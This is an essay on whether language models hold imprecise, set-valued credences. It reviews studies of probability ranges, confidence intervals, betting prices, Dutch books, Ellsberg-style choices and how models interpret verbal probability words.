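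The maximin result has a similar weakness. If a model gives answer A a range of 40 to 60 percent and answer B a range of 20 to 40 percent, A has the higher lower bound, upper bound and midpoint. Maximin chooses A, but so would an agent with precise credences of 0.50 in A and 0.30 in B. Maximin and the midpoint disagree only in unusual cases, such as 40 to 50 percent for A and 20 to 80 percent for B, where maximin favours A and the midpoint favours B. The single probabilities in the comparison came from a separate request, so they could have matched less well just because the model's numbers vary between requests. A fairer test would compare maximin with the midpoint of the same ranges, counting only questions where the two disagree.

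### Keeping the midpoint fixed

The obvious control is to keep the midpoint of the range fixed and change only the amount of evidence. This is easy with balanced results, since five heads in ten tosses and 50 in 100 both give a midpoint of one half. It can also be done at other midpoints. With s = 2, the midpoint of Walley's range is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so k and n can be chosen to keep that value the same. It is also the precise credence of someone who started with credence spread evenly over every possible bias.

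| Evidence | Midpoint | Range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 heads in 10 tosses | 0.50 | 0.417 to 0.583 | 0.167 |
| 50 heads in 100 tosses | 0.50 | 0.490 to 0.510 | 0.020 |
| 2 heads in 10 tosses | 0.25 | 0.167 to 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 24 heads in 98 tosses | 0.25 | 0.240 to 0.260 | 0.020 |

If the width depends only on how confident a model is in heads, the first two ranges should be equally wide, and so should the last two. If the width follows the evidence, the ranges for the longer series should be much narrower. That result would rule out the simplest version of the precise view, on which a range is a loosely rounded number. It wouldn't show that the model's credence is imprecise, because a model with a precise credence could use its range to report how resilient that credence is.

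To check that the model isn't just reacting to a large number in the prompt, a researcher could also mention 1,000 tosses of some other coin. *XU-RS* (2026) sets requirements of this kind for language models trained to spread probability over sets of answers, and a model must meet them before anyone tries to explain its widths. Adding a result that helps distinguish between the answers must reduce the width for the chosen answer in at least 90 percent of paired prompts. Changing an irrelevant detail may alter the widths by no more than 0.02 on average. Ordinary chatbots should have to meet the same requirements.

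Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, came close to running the fixed-midpoint test, but they measured how firmly models held an estimate instead of asking for ranges. They gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or only as totals. They then added 16 new tosses and measured how far the estimate moved. By comparing the influence of the old and new results, they calculated how many new tosses would carry the same weight in the model's estimate as the old evidence. For an ideal reasoner, the old evidence carries the weight of 64 new tosses in both formats.

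These models gave a full list of 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses, and a summary of the same tosses the weight of 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In one comparison, Li and colleagues picked lists and summaries that had led a model to estimates within 0.02 of each other. After seeing the same 16 new tosses, four of the six models tested this way shifted their estimates 1.6 to 2.2 times as far if they had read the summary instead of the list. A fifth shifted its estimate 2.5 times as far if it had read the list. The wording of the question also mattered. The largest model gave a summary of 64 tosses the weight of 9 tosses when asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and 25 when asked how likely heads was on the next toss.

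On Walley's model with s = 2, 64 tosses should produce a range with a width of 0.03. If an AI model's range depended on the same misestimate of the amount of evidence, the width would be 0.18 for a summary that counted as 9 tosses and 0.013 for one that counted as 151, though both ranges could have the right midpoint.

The results changed when models reasoned in writing before they answered. The three open models that Li and colleagues tested this way gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were listed or summarized. They wrote down the old totals, added the new ones and answered from the sum, even if they had miscounted. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave 64 tosses a weight close to 64 in both formats, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a list.

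Li and colleagues propose that the open models keep no running count of their evidence and instead recover its weight by rereading the text each time. If so, a model would have to work out any range that followed the evidence while answering. An interpretationist could accept that, since people also use pencil and paper to decide how sure to be. Someone who thinks a credal set is a standing inner state would find it harder to accept, because the model may contain nothing that corresponds to the width before it starts to write.

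### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

There is far more evidence about the intervals that models give for unknown quantities. It seems relevant here because those intervals are usually too narrow. In the study by Epstein and colleagues discussed earlier, models answered questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, in powers of ten. The requested level of confidence made little difference to the results for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

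| Requested confidence | Share of stated intervals containing the answer | Share of intervals built from token probabilities containing it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 63 percent | 85 percent |
| 95 percent | 59 percent | 89 percent |
| 99 percent | 64 percent | 90 percent |

For the last column, Epstein and colleagues built intervals from the probabilities that the model assigned to different powers of ten as the next token, instead of using intervals the model stated. The results were much closer to the target, so GPT-4o mini's stated intervals left out a good deal of uncertainty present in its token probabilities.

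To explain the pattern, Epstein and colleagues suggest that models have a kind of tunnel vision. A model behaves as if each reply drew on only a random slice of its full probability distribution and treated that slice as the whole. If the slice contains 65 percent of the distribution, a "99 percent" interval will cover 99 percent of the slice, or about 64 percent of the total. A "90 percent" interval will cover about 59 percent. This roughly fits the observed figures, though they present the idea as an assumption. They also found that widening every interval by an amount calculated from the model's past misses brought coverage up to the requested level without changing the model itself.

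More recent models do better but still fall short. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models for 90 percent intervals on 1,000 questions about future quantities, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search a collection of older news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, and its intervals contained the true value 79.1 percent of the time, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4 percent and GPT-5.4 at 75.3 percent. The worst model scored 61.5 percent. Newer models generally beat older ones from the same company, so today's models may well be closer to 90 percent.

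The widths of the models' intervals did carry some information. All 11 models tended to give wider intervals, relative to the size of the quantity, when their estimates were further from the truth. Three models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at several confidence levels also widened their intervals when asked for higher confidence, though not by enough. When the prompt named no level, the share of true values inside GPT-5.4's intervals fell from 75 to 68 percent. These results count against the idea that an interval's width is only a stock response, at least for quantities.

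Poor coverage shows that a model is miscalibrated, but not that it lacks a credal set, because a believer with a credal set can also be badly calibrated. Suppose someone's credal set for the distance between two towns consists of bell curves with a standard deviation of 20 km and centres running from 290 to 310 km. Her credence that the towns are more than 300 km apart is then imprecise, and runs from 0.31 to 0.69. Yet every curve puts 90 percent of its weight within 33 km of its centre. If her estimates of distances are typically wrong by 60 km, most of her 90 percent intervals will miss the true distance.

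## Whether buying and selling prices match the range

A model could widen or narrow its stated ranges with the evidence and still have a precise credence, because a range can also report how easily that credence would change. Betting prices can distinguish a precise credence from an imprecise one. If a model's credence that a company will survive is exactly 0.45, and it cares only about expected profit, it should pay up to $0.45 for a ticket that returns $1 if the company survives and sell one for anything above $0.45, however thin its evidence. If its credal set instead runs from 0.30 to 0.60, the highest price it would pay should be below the lowest price it would accept.

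### Two prices for one ticket

Walley defined lower and upper probabilities through these prices. The lower probability of A is the highest price at which a person would buy a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which she would sell one. To sell a ticket, she takes the money now and promises to pay $1 if A turns out to be true.

Older theories, such as Bruno de Finetti's, gave each person a single fair price for a bet. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) objects that this assumes the person is willing to either buy or sell at almost any price, whereas Walley's theory allows them to do neither.

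Her two prices follow from her credal set. At a price of x dollars, the expected profit is p(A) − x from buying and x − p(A) from selling. If the members of her set give A between 0.30 and 0.60, they all favour buying only below $0.30 and all favour selling only above $0.60. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) gives the example of a bet that a die will land on six, where the die comes from a collection of different dice. A person who doesn't know which die will be rolled should base her buying price on the die least likely to land on six, and her selling price on the die most likely to.

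A model that gives the company a 30 to 60 percent chance of survival should therefore trade as follows:

| Ticket pays $1 if the company | Buys at | No commitment | Sells at |
|---|---|---|---|
| survives | up to $0.30 | $0.30 to $0.60 | $0.60 or more |
| closes | up to $0.40 | $0.40 to $0.70 | $0.70 or more |

The two rows describe the same commitments. If the model sells a survival ticket for $0.60, it gains $0.60 if the company closes and loses $0.40 if the company survives. Buying a closure ticket for $0.40 has the same results. So the lowest selling price for A is $1 minus the highest buying price for "not A", a relationship that *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* calls conjugacy.

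*Imprecise probability trees* (2008) treats the gap between the prices as a measure of imprecision. The gap is zero for a precise credence and the full $1 for a completely ignorant person, since she won't pay anything for the ticket or sell it for less than $1.

Because of conjugacy, a researcher could also measure the gap from buying prices alone. The model in the table pays at most $0.30 for a survival ticket and $0.40 for a closure ticket, or $0.70 for a pair that is certain to return $1. The $0.30 difference is the width of its range. Yang and colleagues require betting prices to add up to exactly $1, so their prices couldn't show a gap even if the model had one.

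### Sure loss and coherence

Suppose a model would buy a survival ticket for $0.50 and sell one for $0.40. A trader could sell the model a ticket for $0.50 and buy it back for $0.40, and the model would lose $0.10 whether or not the company survives. Philosophers call a set of trades that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

Ranges for different propositions can also combine to produce a sure loss. A model that gave "60 to 80 percent" for both survival and closure would pay $0.60 for each ticket, spending $1.20 for a guaranteed return of $1.

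A model is safe from sure loss if at least one probability function p fits inside all its ranges. Every trade it accepts then has an expected profit of zero or more under p, so its trades can't add up to a loss in every possible outcome. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* credits Smith (1961) and Williams (1976) with the general result that someone who prices bets this way is rational exactly when her odds determine lower and upper probabilities. But avoiding sure loss is no evidence of a credal set, because a model that refused every bet would also avoid it.

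Coherence requires more than avoiding sure loss. A model that gave the stock answer "30 to 60 percent" for both survival and closure would face no sure loss, since a credence of 0.50 fits both ranges. But its offer to sell a closure ticket for $0.60 is in effect an offer to buy a survival ticket for $0.40, and it says it would pay only $0.30. Its prices are therefore incoherent. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) describes the standard repair, called natural extension, which replaces each buying price with the highest one that the model's prices imply. Here it narrows both ranges to 40 to 60 percent.

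The same reasoning explains the earlier rule for adding ranges. A ticket on closure within two years and another on closure in the following three together equal a ticket on closure within five, so a model's buying price for the five-year ticket can't coherently be lower than the sum of its buying prices for the other two.

### Trading against a model's stated probabilities

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated how much a trader could win for certain from 15 models. They showed each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given band. They asked about 14 overlapping events on each of 100 stock-days, one question per conversation, and treated every stated probability as a price at which the trader could either buy or sell.

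In one set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock's price, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to either one. At those prices, a trader could buy bets that each paid $1 on the first two outcomes for $0.7833 in total, sell the same bet on either one happening for $0.8167, and keep about $0.033 whatever the stock did. The guaranteed profit, averaged over stock-days, ranged from 0.002 per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005.

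Using a single number as both the buying and selling price leaves no gap between them, so these losses count against a model only if the number is its fair price. But the results show how large a gap each model would need. Andrews and Sarkar prove that their profit measure equals the smallest adjustment, up or down, to each stated probability that would make the whole set consistent. A model could therefore avoid the sure loss by buying at that much below each number and selling at that much above it. GPT-OSS-120B would need a gap of less than half a cent on average, and Mistral Small 3.2 would need about $0.40.

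A defender of the set view might suggest that these models used different members of a credal set to answer different questions. Each member is consistent, but answers drawn from several members need not be. This could also explain why GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency almost disappeared when all 14 events were in one prompt, since it might then have used one member throughout. A simpler explanation is that a model can make numbers add up when they are all in the same prompt. GPT-OSS-120B also gave the same answer in all five runs 95 percent of the time, so it was not choosing members at random. Its answers became less consistent when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent, which has nothing to do with the evidence about the stock.

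### Other reasons for a gap

A person with a precise credence may also have two prices, for example because she is risk-averse. Suppose her credence in A is 0.45, she has $100, and her satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her wealth, so each extra dollar matters less to her. For a ticket that pays $50 if A is true, she would pay at most about $19.55 and would sell for no less than about $25.65. Those prices are $0.39 and $0.51 per dollar of prize, and someone who read them as probabilities would wrongly infer a range of 39 to 51 percent. If the ticket pays only $1, the gap per dollar shrinks to about a quarter of a cent. A gap that comes from a credal set wouldn't shrink like this, so varying the prize can help separate the two.

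She might also worry that the other trader knows more than she does. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the trader already knows what will happen to the company and will trade only if sure to win. An offer to sell her a survival ticket is then some evidence that the company will fail, so she should pay at most $0.38. By the same reasoning, she should sell for no less than $0.52. Her credence before anyone offers to trade is still exactly 0.45.

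People also tend to ask more for an object they own than they would have paid for it. Economists call this the endowment effect, and it can produce a gap between buying and selling prices even for a coffee mug. Finally, a model could have learned from human writing that buyers start low, sellers start high, and dealers quote one price to buy and a higher one to sell. A model that imitated them would produce a gap in the direction Walley's theory predicts, even if it had no credence at all.

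Asking only for buying prices, as conjugacy allows, would remove the endowment effect and most of the talk about selling, but not risk aversion or suspicion. To account for those, a researcher needs to compare the uncertain event with one of exactly known probability.

### How someone with a credal set chooses

A credal set doesn't determine what to do when different options are best under different members. The two rules already discussed for such cases are maximin, which chooses the option with the highest minimum expected value, and Levi's rule (E-admissibility), which permits any option that is best under at least one member. A third rule, maximality, excludes an option only if some single alternative is better under every member.

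The rules can disagree even about a simple menu. Suppose someone's credence in survival runs from 0.30 to 0.60 and she must choose one of three things:

| Option | Expected value at 0.30 | Expected value at 0.60 | Maximin | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 if the company survives | $30 | $60 | no | yes | yes |
| $100 if the company closes | $70 | $40 | no | yes | yes |
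| $45 in cash | $45 | $45 | yes | yes | no |

The cash has the best worst case, so maximin selects it. Levi's rule forbids it, because one of the two tickets is worth at least $50 whatever the chance of survival. Maximality permits all three, since neither ticket beats the cash at every probability in the range. Someone with a precise credence of 0.45 in survival would value the closure ticket at $55 and take it.

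The choice of rule also affects which trades are acceptable inside the price gap. If a trader offers to buy survival tickets from her or sell them to her at $0.45, she should decline under maximin, because either trade has a negative expected value under some member of her set. Under the other two rules, she may buy, sell or decline. So a model that gives a range of 30 to 60 percent and then buys at $0.40 is inconsistent only if it follows maximin. Refusing to buy at $0.20 or agreeing to buy at $0.70 would contradict the range under any of the three rules.

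Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, explains why a standard statistical analysis of choices can't capture Levi's version of the set view. The analysis gives every option a single value, so two options with the same value count as equally good, but on Levi's theory two acceptable options may be incomparable.

A small bonus, like the extra dollar in the example of the two coins, can distinguish incomparability from indifference. Larger changes in the amount offered can also measure the range. Suppose a person sometimes chooses a ticket that pays $100 if the company survives and sometimes chooses $45 in cash instead. If her credence runs from 0.30 to 0.60, the cash is clearly better only above $60 and clearly worse only below $30. A researcher could find both ends of the range by raising and lowering the amount of cash until the person always makes the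 same choice.

The changes have to go in both directions. If she always takes the cash, even after a dollar is added to the ticket, she may prefer the cash out of caution. A model's choice might also stay the same because the model rounds, so the test needs a control like the well-tested coins, such as a ticket with a known 45 percent chance of winning.

### Unknown urns and coffee mugs

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested small open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families on a version of Ellsberg's urn problem. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. The model had to choose an urn, and drawing a red ball from either one won the same prize.

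Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, a much stronger preference than people typically show. An instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 mostly followed the order of the options, which made it seem to have no preference.

The set view predicts this preference for the known urn if the models follow maximin. If the credence in red for the unknown urn runs from 0.30 to 0.70, a bet that pays $30 on red has an expected value as low as $9, compared with $15 for the known urn. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain the preference, because someone with a precise credence of 0.50 in red for both urns faces the same risk with each.

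The design leaves other explanations open, though. The example prompt that Tak and colleagues print pays out only on red. A model with a precise credence of 0.45 that the unknown urn will yield red should prefer the known urn too. Only a prize for black would reveal the difference, since this model should then switch to the unknown urn. The researchers also had the software pick the most probable token at every step, so a slight leaning towards the word "known" could produce the same choice every time. And since Ellsberg's paradox is famous, the models' training data probably includes many accounts of people choosing the known urn.

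Raising the prize on the unknown urn would help distinguish a slight leaning toward the known urn from a maximin choice. A model with a slight leaning should switch when the prize rises from $30 to $31, while a maximin agent with a range from 0.30 to 0.70 should switch only when it passes $50. This test wouldn't rule out a learned dislike of unknown urns, but it would measure its strength, and a researcher could then check whether the dislike weakened as the model saw more balls drawn.

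Tak and colleagues also asked for buying and selling prices, but for ordinary goods such as a mug, a notebook and a travel umbrella. In one conversation the model had just received the item and gave the lowest price it would accept. In another it didn't own the item and gave the highest price it would pay. Every model they tested gave a lower selling price than buying price. Qwen3-4B's selling price averaged $5.17 and its buying price $7.89.

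This is the reverse of both Walley's pattern, in which the selling price is higher, and the human endowment effect. If the model traded at these prices, a trader could sell it an item for $7.89, buy it back for $5.17 and keep $2.72. Tak and colleagues suspected that the model took selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted. Qwen3-4B asked for $4.13 when told that the item was an unexpected gift and someone else wanted to buy it, and $3.84 when told that it wanted to get rid of the item. Both figures were still far below its buying price. Tak and colleagues suggest that post-training may have taught models to offer fair or generous prices.

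Models don't all err in this direction. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 human biases, including the difference between selling and buying prices, and found evidence of every bias in at least some models.

Neither result bears directly on credence. A mug's value does not depend on whether some proposition is true, so its price does not reflect a probability. A gap between its buying and selling prices may reflect doubt about what mugs cost or about what a mug could be worth to a language model. One item on Tak and colleagues' list, a raffle ticket, does depend on chance, but they report only averages over the whole list. The experiment does show that the words "buy" and "sell" can move a model's price by a third or more in the wrong direction. In a test with bets, this tendency to sell for less could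 hide a real gap.

### Decisions that disagree with a stated probability

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared models' bets with the single probability that each model gave for the same event. They used open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would reach $100 billion in revenue in 2027. They measured the confidence of seven models, either by asking for it or by using the probabilities of the tokens "true" and "false". Then they told each model the market's probability and invited it to bet.

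The models were given one of two betting goals. A bettor who wants to maximize expected wealth should stake everything whenever her credence differs from the price. A bettor who wants to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth should stake more as the difference grows. For example, with a credence of 0.45 and a price of $0.35, she should stake about 15 percent of her money on the event. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin.

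On the real questions, each model bet in the direction its confidence implied at most 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models bet in the opposite direction in most cases. For the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the ideal than not betting at all.

A credal set could explain some of this. If a model's credence runs from 0.30 to 0.60 and the market price is $0.40, Levi's rule permits a bet either way, even if the model would give 0.45 when asked for one number. But each model's bets went in much the same direction under both goals, with a correlation of about 85 to 90 percent, so something consistent other than the measured confidence was guiding them. Deferring to the market can't explain the opposite bets either, since moving part of the way towards the market's probability would only call for a smaller bet. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest ones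 in Smolin and Wilder's later study acted much more in line with their stated probabilities.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's decision reveals anything that its stated probability leaves out. Four models received descriptions of patients in four medical settings, such as heart disease and infant fever. In one conversation, each model estimated the probability of the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. If the stated probability sums up what the model believes about the patient, someone who knows that probability should learn nothing more about the patient from the decision.

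In all 16 pairings of model and setting, the decision gave some information about the true diagnosis beyond the stated probability, though usually not much. Using the decision along with the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5 or 6 percent on average for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5, and by 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. In 9 of the 16 pairings, the decisions shifted steadily in one direction as the stated probability rose.

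The extra information that Yamin and colleagues detected was about which way the evidence points, so it is probably not the width of a hidden range. Suppose a model's credences run from 0.40 to 0.50 for one patient and from 0.20 to 0.70 for another. If the midpoint of 0.45 is accurate for both, the patients are equally likely to be ill. The model might decline to decide only about the second patient, but that wouldn't help anyone predict which of them has the disease. A model with a precise credence would leave information about the direction of the evidence out of its stated number if it rounded the credence or reported it with some random error.

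The option of declining to decide would be more useful if researchers also asked models for probability ranges. They could then compare patients whose ranges have the same midpoint and check whether models decline more often when the range is wide.

The size of a bet can also reveal confidence. In a pilot study, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models predicted whether six other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. The three models bet between 1 and 100,000 units of an invented currency on each prediction, at even odds.

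| Stake | Number of bets | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9 percent |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0 percent |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1 percent |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8 percent |

Stakes clearly tracked accuracy, so the models' bets weren't arbitrary. (An older study, *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), asked models for fair betting odds on their own answers and found no significant link between those odds and accuracy except in GPT-4o.) But someone with precise credences would also stake more when she was surer. Every prediction in Todasco's study required a bet on one side, so a model couldn't refuse both. The closest it could come was to stake one coin, as Qwen 3 Max did on every question in the first round of one run. Small stakes may also reflect the budget, since each model started with a million coins and had to place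 150 bets in the first round, which allowed an average of about 6,700 coins per bet.

### A test with both prices

None of these studies collected both a buying and a selling price from a model for the same uncertain event. Published experiments that do so are hard to find, but the existing work suggests how to run one.

A researcher would begin by describing a company and asking for a range. In separate conversations, so that the model couldn't simply copy the range into its prices, she would offer it a ticket that pays $1 if the company survives. The model could buy at the stated price, sell at that price, or do neither. She would say that a computer had drawn the price at random, which removes any reason to fear a better-informed trader, and she would shuffle the order of the options. If the model had said "30 to 60 percent", the three kinds of agent should respond like this:

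| Price | Precise credence of 0.45 | Credal set with maximin | Credal set with Levi's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | buy | buy | buy |
| $0.40 | buy | neither | any of the three |
| $0.50 | sell | neither | any of the three |
| $0.70 | sell | sell | sell |

She would then repeat the offers with a ticket that pays if the company closes. Selling a survival ticket for $0.60 and buying a closure ticket for $0.40 are the same bet, so a model that accepts one and refuses the other is responding to the wording.

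The "neither" option needs its own control, because a model may choose it for reasons unrelated to the evidence. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-8B a choice between $20 and $30, the model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't actually receive money and should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30. To measure this kind of reluctance, the researcher would make the same offers for an urn with 45 red balls out of 100. Because the urn's probability is known, refusing to trade on it at $0.40 would not show imprecision. Only the amount by which the model's gap between buying and selling prices is larger for the company than for the urn would count as evidence of imprecision.

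Some models can pass such a control. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of past cases from which they could work out the true chance of an outcome, then asked separately for the probability and for decisions at nine cost thresholds. On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no errors in the probabilities or the decisions. With reasoning switched off, it chose the option that matched the probability only 87 to 90 percent of the time, even when the prompt stated the probability. A gap between its buying and selling prices in that setting could easily be an arithmetic mistake.

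The test would need many companies for which the model states ranges of different widths around similar midpoints. The set view predicts a wide gap between buying and selling prices for "30 to 60 percent" and almost none for "44 to 46 percent". If the two gaps were equal, the extra width would not affect the model's bets.

The test would also need repeated samples, but a model might reach a precise credence of 0.35 in one conversation and 0.55 in the next. At a price of $0.45 it would sell in the first and buy in the second, and the combined record would look like the free choice that Levi's rule allows. To rule this out, the researcher could borrow a step from Smolin and Wilder, who sampled several answers from the same line of reasoning. She would let the model reason about the company once, without naming a price, and then continue from that reasoning many times with different offers.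 If the model's credence were precise, its trades should switch from buying to selling at a single price, about as sharply as they do for the urn. If it still declined both sides over a wide band of prices, variation between conversations couldn't be the cause.

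## What vague words reveal

Models usually express doubt with words such as "likely" or "possibly" rather than with probability ranges or betting prices. These words can be vague for reasons unrelated to the speaker's credence, so a vague word does not necessarily indicate a vague belief.

### Three spreads behind one word

Suppose a model describes a young company as "likely" to survive for five years. One reader may take that to mean 60 percent and another 80 percent. The model may also use "likely" for different credences, such as 0.65 on one occasion and 0.80 on another. And its credence in this company's survival may itself be imprecise, ranging from 0.60 to 0.80. All three can look like "a range of probabilities for 'likely'", but only imprecise credence would support the set view.

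Disagreement between hearers is the easiest to measure. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) had 924 people read sentences from US intelligence reports and estimate the probability the writers had in mind. The estimates averaged 73 percent for "likely", with a standard deviation of 13 points, and 29 percent for "unlikely", with a standard deviation of 21 points.

Researchers can see how broadly a person uses a word by observing them on many occasions. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes an experiment in which people looked at spinners, discs divided into coloured sectors, and put the chance of landing on one colour into words. Twenty people produced 111 different phrases for 11 spinners. Each person's phrases covered a wider spread of spinners than their numbers did. In about half of the cases, the use of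 a phrase varied more between occasions for the same person than it did between people. People judge the proportions of such discs very accurately, so their credences were probably close to precise, and most of the spread came from the words.

Showing that the belief itself is imprecise takes a different test. Wallsten and Budescu call a person's uncertainty about an event precise if she can place the event in a complete likelihood ranking of a rich set of other events. Someone with a precise credence of 0.45 in the company's survival can say whether survival is more or less likely than landing on yellow on a disc that is 40 percent yellow, or on one that is 50 percent yellow. Someone whose credal set runs from 0.30 to 0.60 can't rank survival against either disc, whichever word she uses to describe its likelihood.

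People can use a vague word even when their credence is precise. Someone who knows that an urn holds 70 red balls out of 100 may still say "it'll probably be red." People can also give a precise number when their credence is imprecise. In another experiment that Wallsten and Budescu review, people judged whether factual statements were true, using words in one session and numbers in another. They used the middle of the scale more often with numbers. Wallsten and Budescu suggest that people with vague opinions find 50 percent convenient because it is equally defensible whether the statement turns out to be true or false.

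### The curve for a single word

In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) collected the average meanings of 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, doctors, science writers and others. Most averages varied only modestly from study to study, but "possible" had distinctly different meanings for different people. They also found that, as a rough rule, modifiers such as "very" halve the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70 percent, "very likely" should mean about 85 percent.

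Averages don't show the range of probabilities a word covers. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) represented that range with a membership function, which gives every probability a score from 0 (the word doesn't fit it at all) to 1 (the word fits it perfectly). *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) drew a simple version from each person's lowest, best and highest probability for a word. The curve rises in a straight line from 0 at the lowest value to 1 at the best, then falls in a straight line to 0 at the highest.

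Suppose a woman says that "likely" fits 75 percent best and never means less than 55 percent or more than 85. Her curve looks like this:

| Probability | How well "likely" fits |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0 |

The score at 0.65, for example, is (0.65 − 0.55)/(0.75 − 0.55), or 0.50. These scores aren't probabilities and needn't add up to 1. If she uses "likely" wherever it scores at least 0.50, the word covers the range from 0.65 to 0.80. She could say it with a precise credence of 0.70 or with a credal set that runs from 0.65 to 0.80, and a listener who knew her whole curve couldn't tell which.

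Real curves are often wide. In the 1986 experiments, according to Wallsten and Budescu, the median person's range was about 10 points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". The curves are also stable. In *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987) measured them twice for 20 graduate students, usually a day or two apart. Each student's two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.86 on average, but the curves differed substantially between students. The width of a curve is thus mostly a lasting feature of someone's vocabulary, present before she formed any opinion about the company.

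Rapoport and colleagues consider it meaningless to average curves from different people. If ten people each used "likely" for a range five percentage points wide, but centred their ranges at different values from 60 to 80 percent, the average curve would be broader than any one person's. Pooling answers from many language models has the same effect.

The probability people read into a word also depends on context. The US National Weather Service told its forecasters to use "chance" only for a 30 to 50 percent probability of rain. In a study that Wallsten and Budescu cite, forecasters read the same word as 39 percent on average when it described a twisted ankle being sprained, which is common, and as 18 percent when it described severe effects from a flu shot, which are rare.

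### What models take the words to mean

In 2024, Belém and colleagues found that models translate probability phrases into numbers broadly as people do, but that a model's reading of someone else's "likely" partly reflects its own opinion. According to Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, those models gave the same phrase a higher number when it accompanied a statement they took to be true. People do this too, but much less.

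Petridis and colleagues removed the statements and asked only about the words. They showed 19 models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, eleven expressions from "impossible" to "certain". Each model assigned each expression a whole number from 0 to 100, ten times without explanation and ten times with a short reason.

On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave nearly the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most other expressions somewhat higher values than people did. The gap was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people, and the models also disagreed with one another most about that word. The models' values for opposites came closer to adding up to 100 than people's did. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" sum to about 96, compared with 85 for people.

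Asking for a reason usually made each model's answers more consistent but increased the differences between models. "Possible" was again an exception, since several strong models gave much more varied numbers for it when asked for a reason. Some small models lost track of the task. GPT-5.4 nano once gave "impossible" a 90 percent chance, and GPT-OSS-20B began to estimate how likely the text of the prompt was to occur in ordinary writing.

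A round-trip test checked whether each model used probability words consistently. The model received a number, such as 63, and chose a word for it. In a separate query, it received that word and returned a number. If it chose "likely" for 63 and then returned 70 for "likely", the error was 7 points. Each model made 150 round trips. A model that always returned 50 would have an average error of 25 points, so word choices that produce an error near that are useless. Some error is unavoidable, because a model that returns only k different numbers must miss by at least 25/k points on average.

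| Model | Different numbers given back | Unavoidable error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

Fifteen of the 19 models beat 25. Petridis and colleagues couldn't distinguish the results of one of the others, Mistral 7B, from chance. Consistency in word choice also varied. GPT-5.4 almost always picked the same word for a given number, while Gemma 4 8B used about three different words in five tries. The better models resemble people here, since Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found that people's answers agreed closely whether they translated words to numbers or numbers to words.

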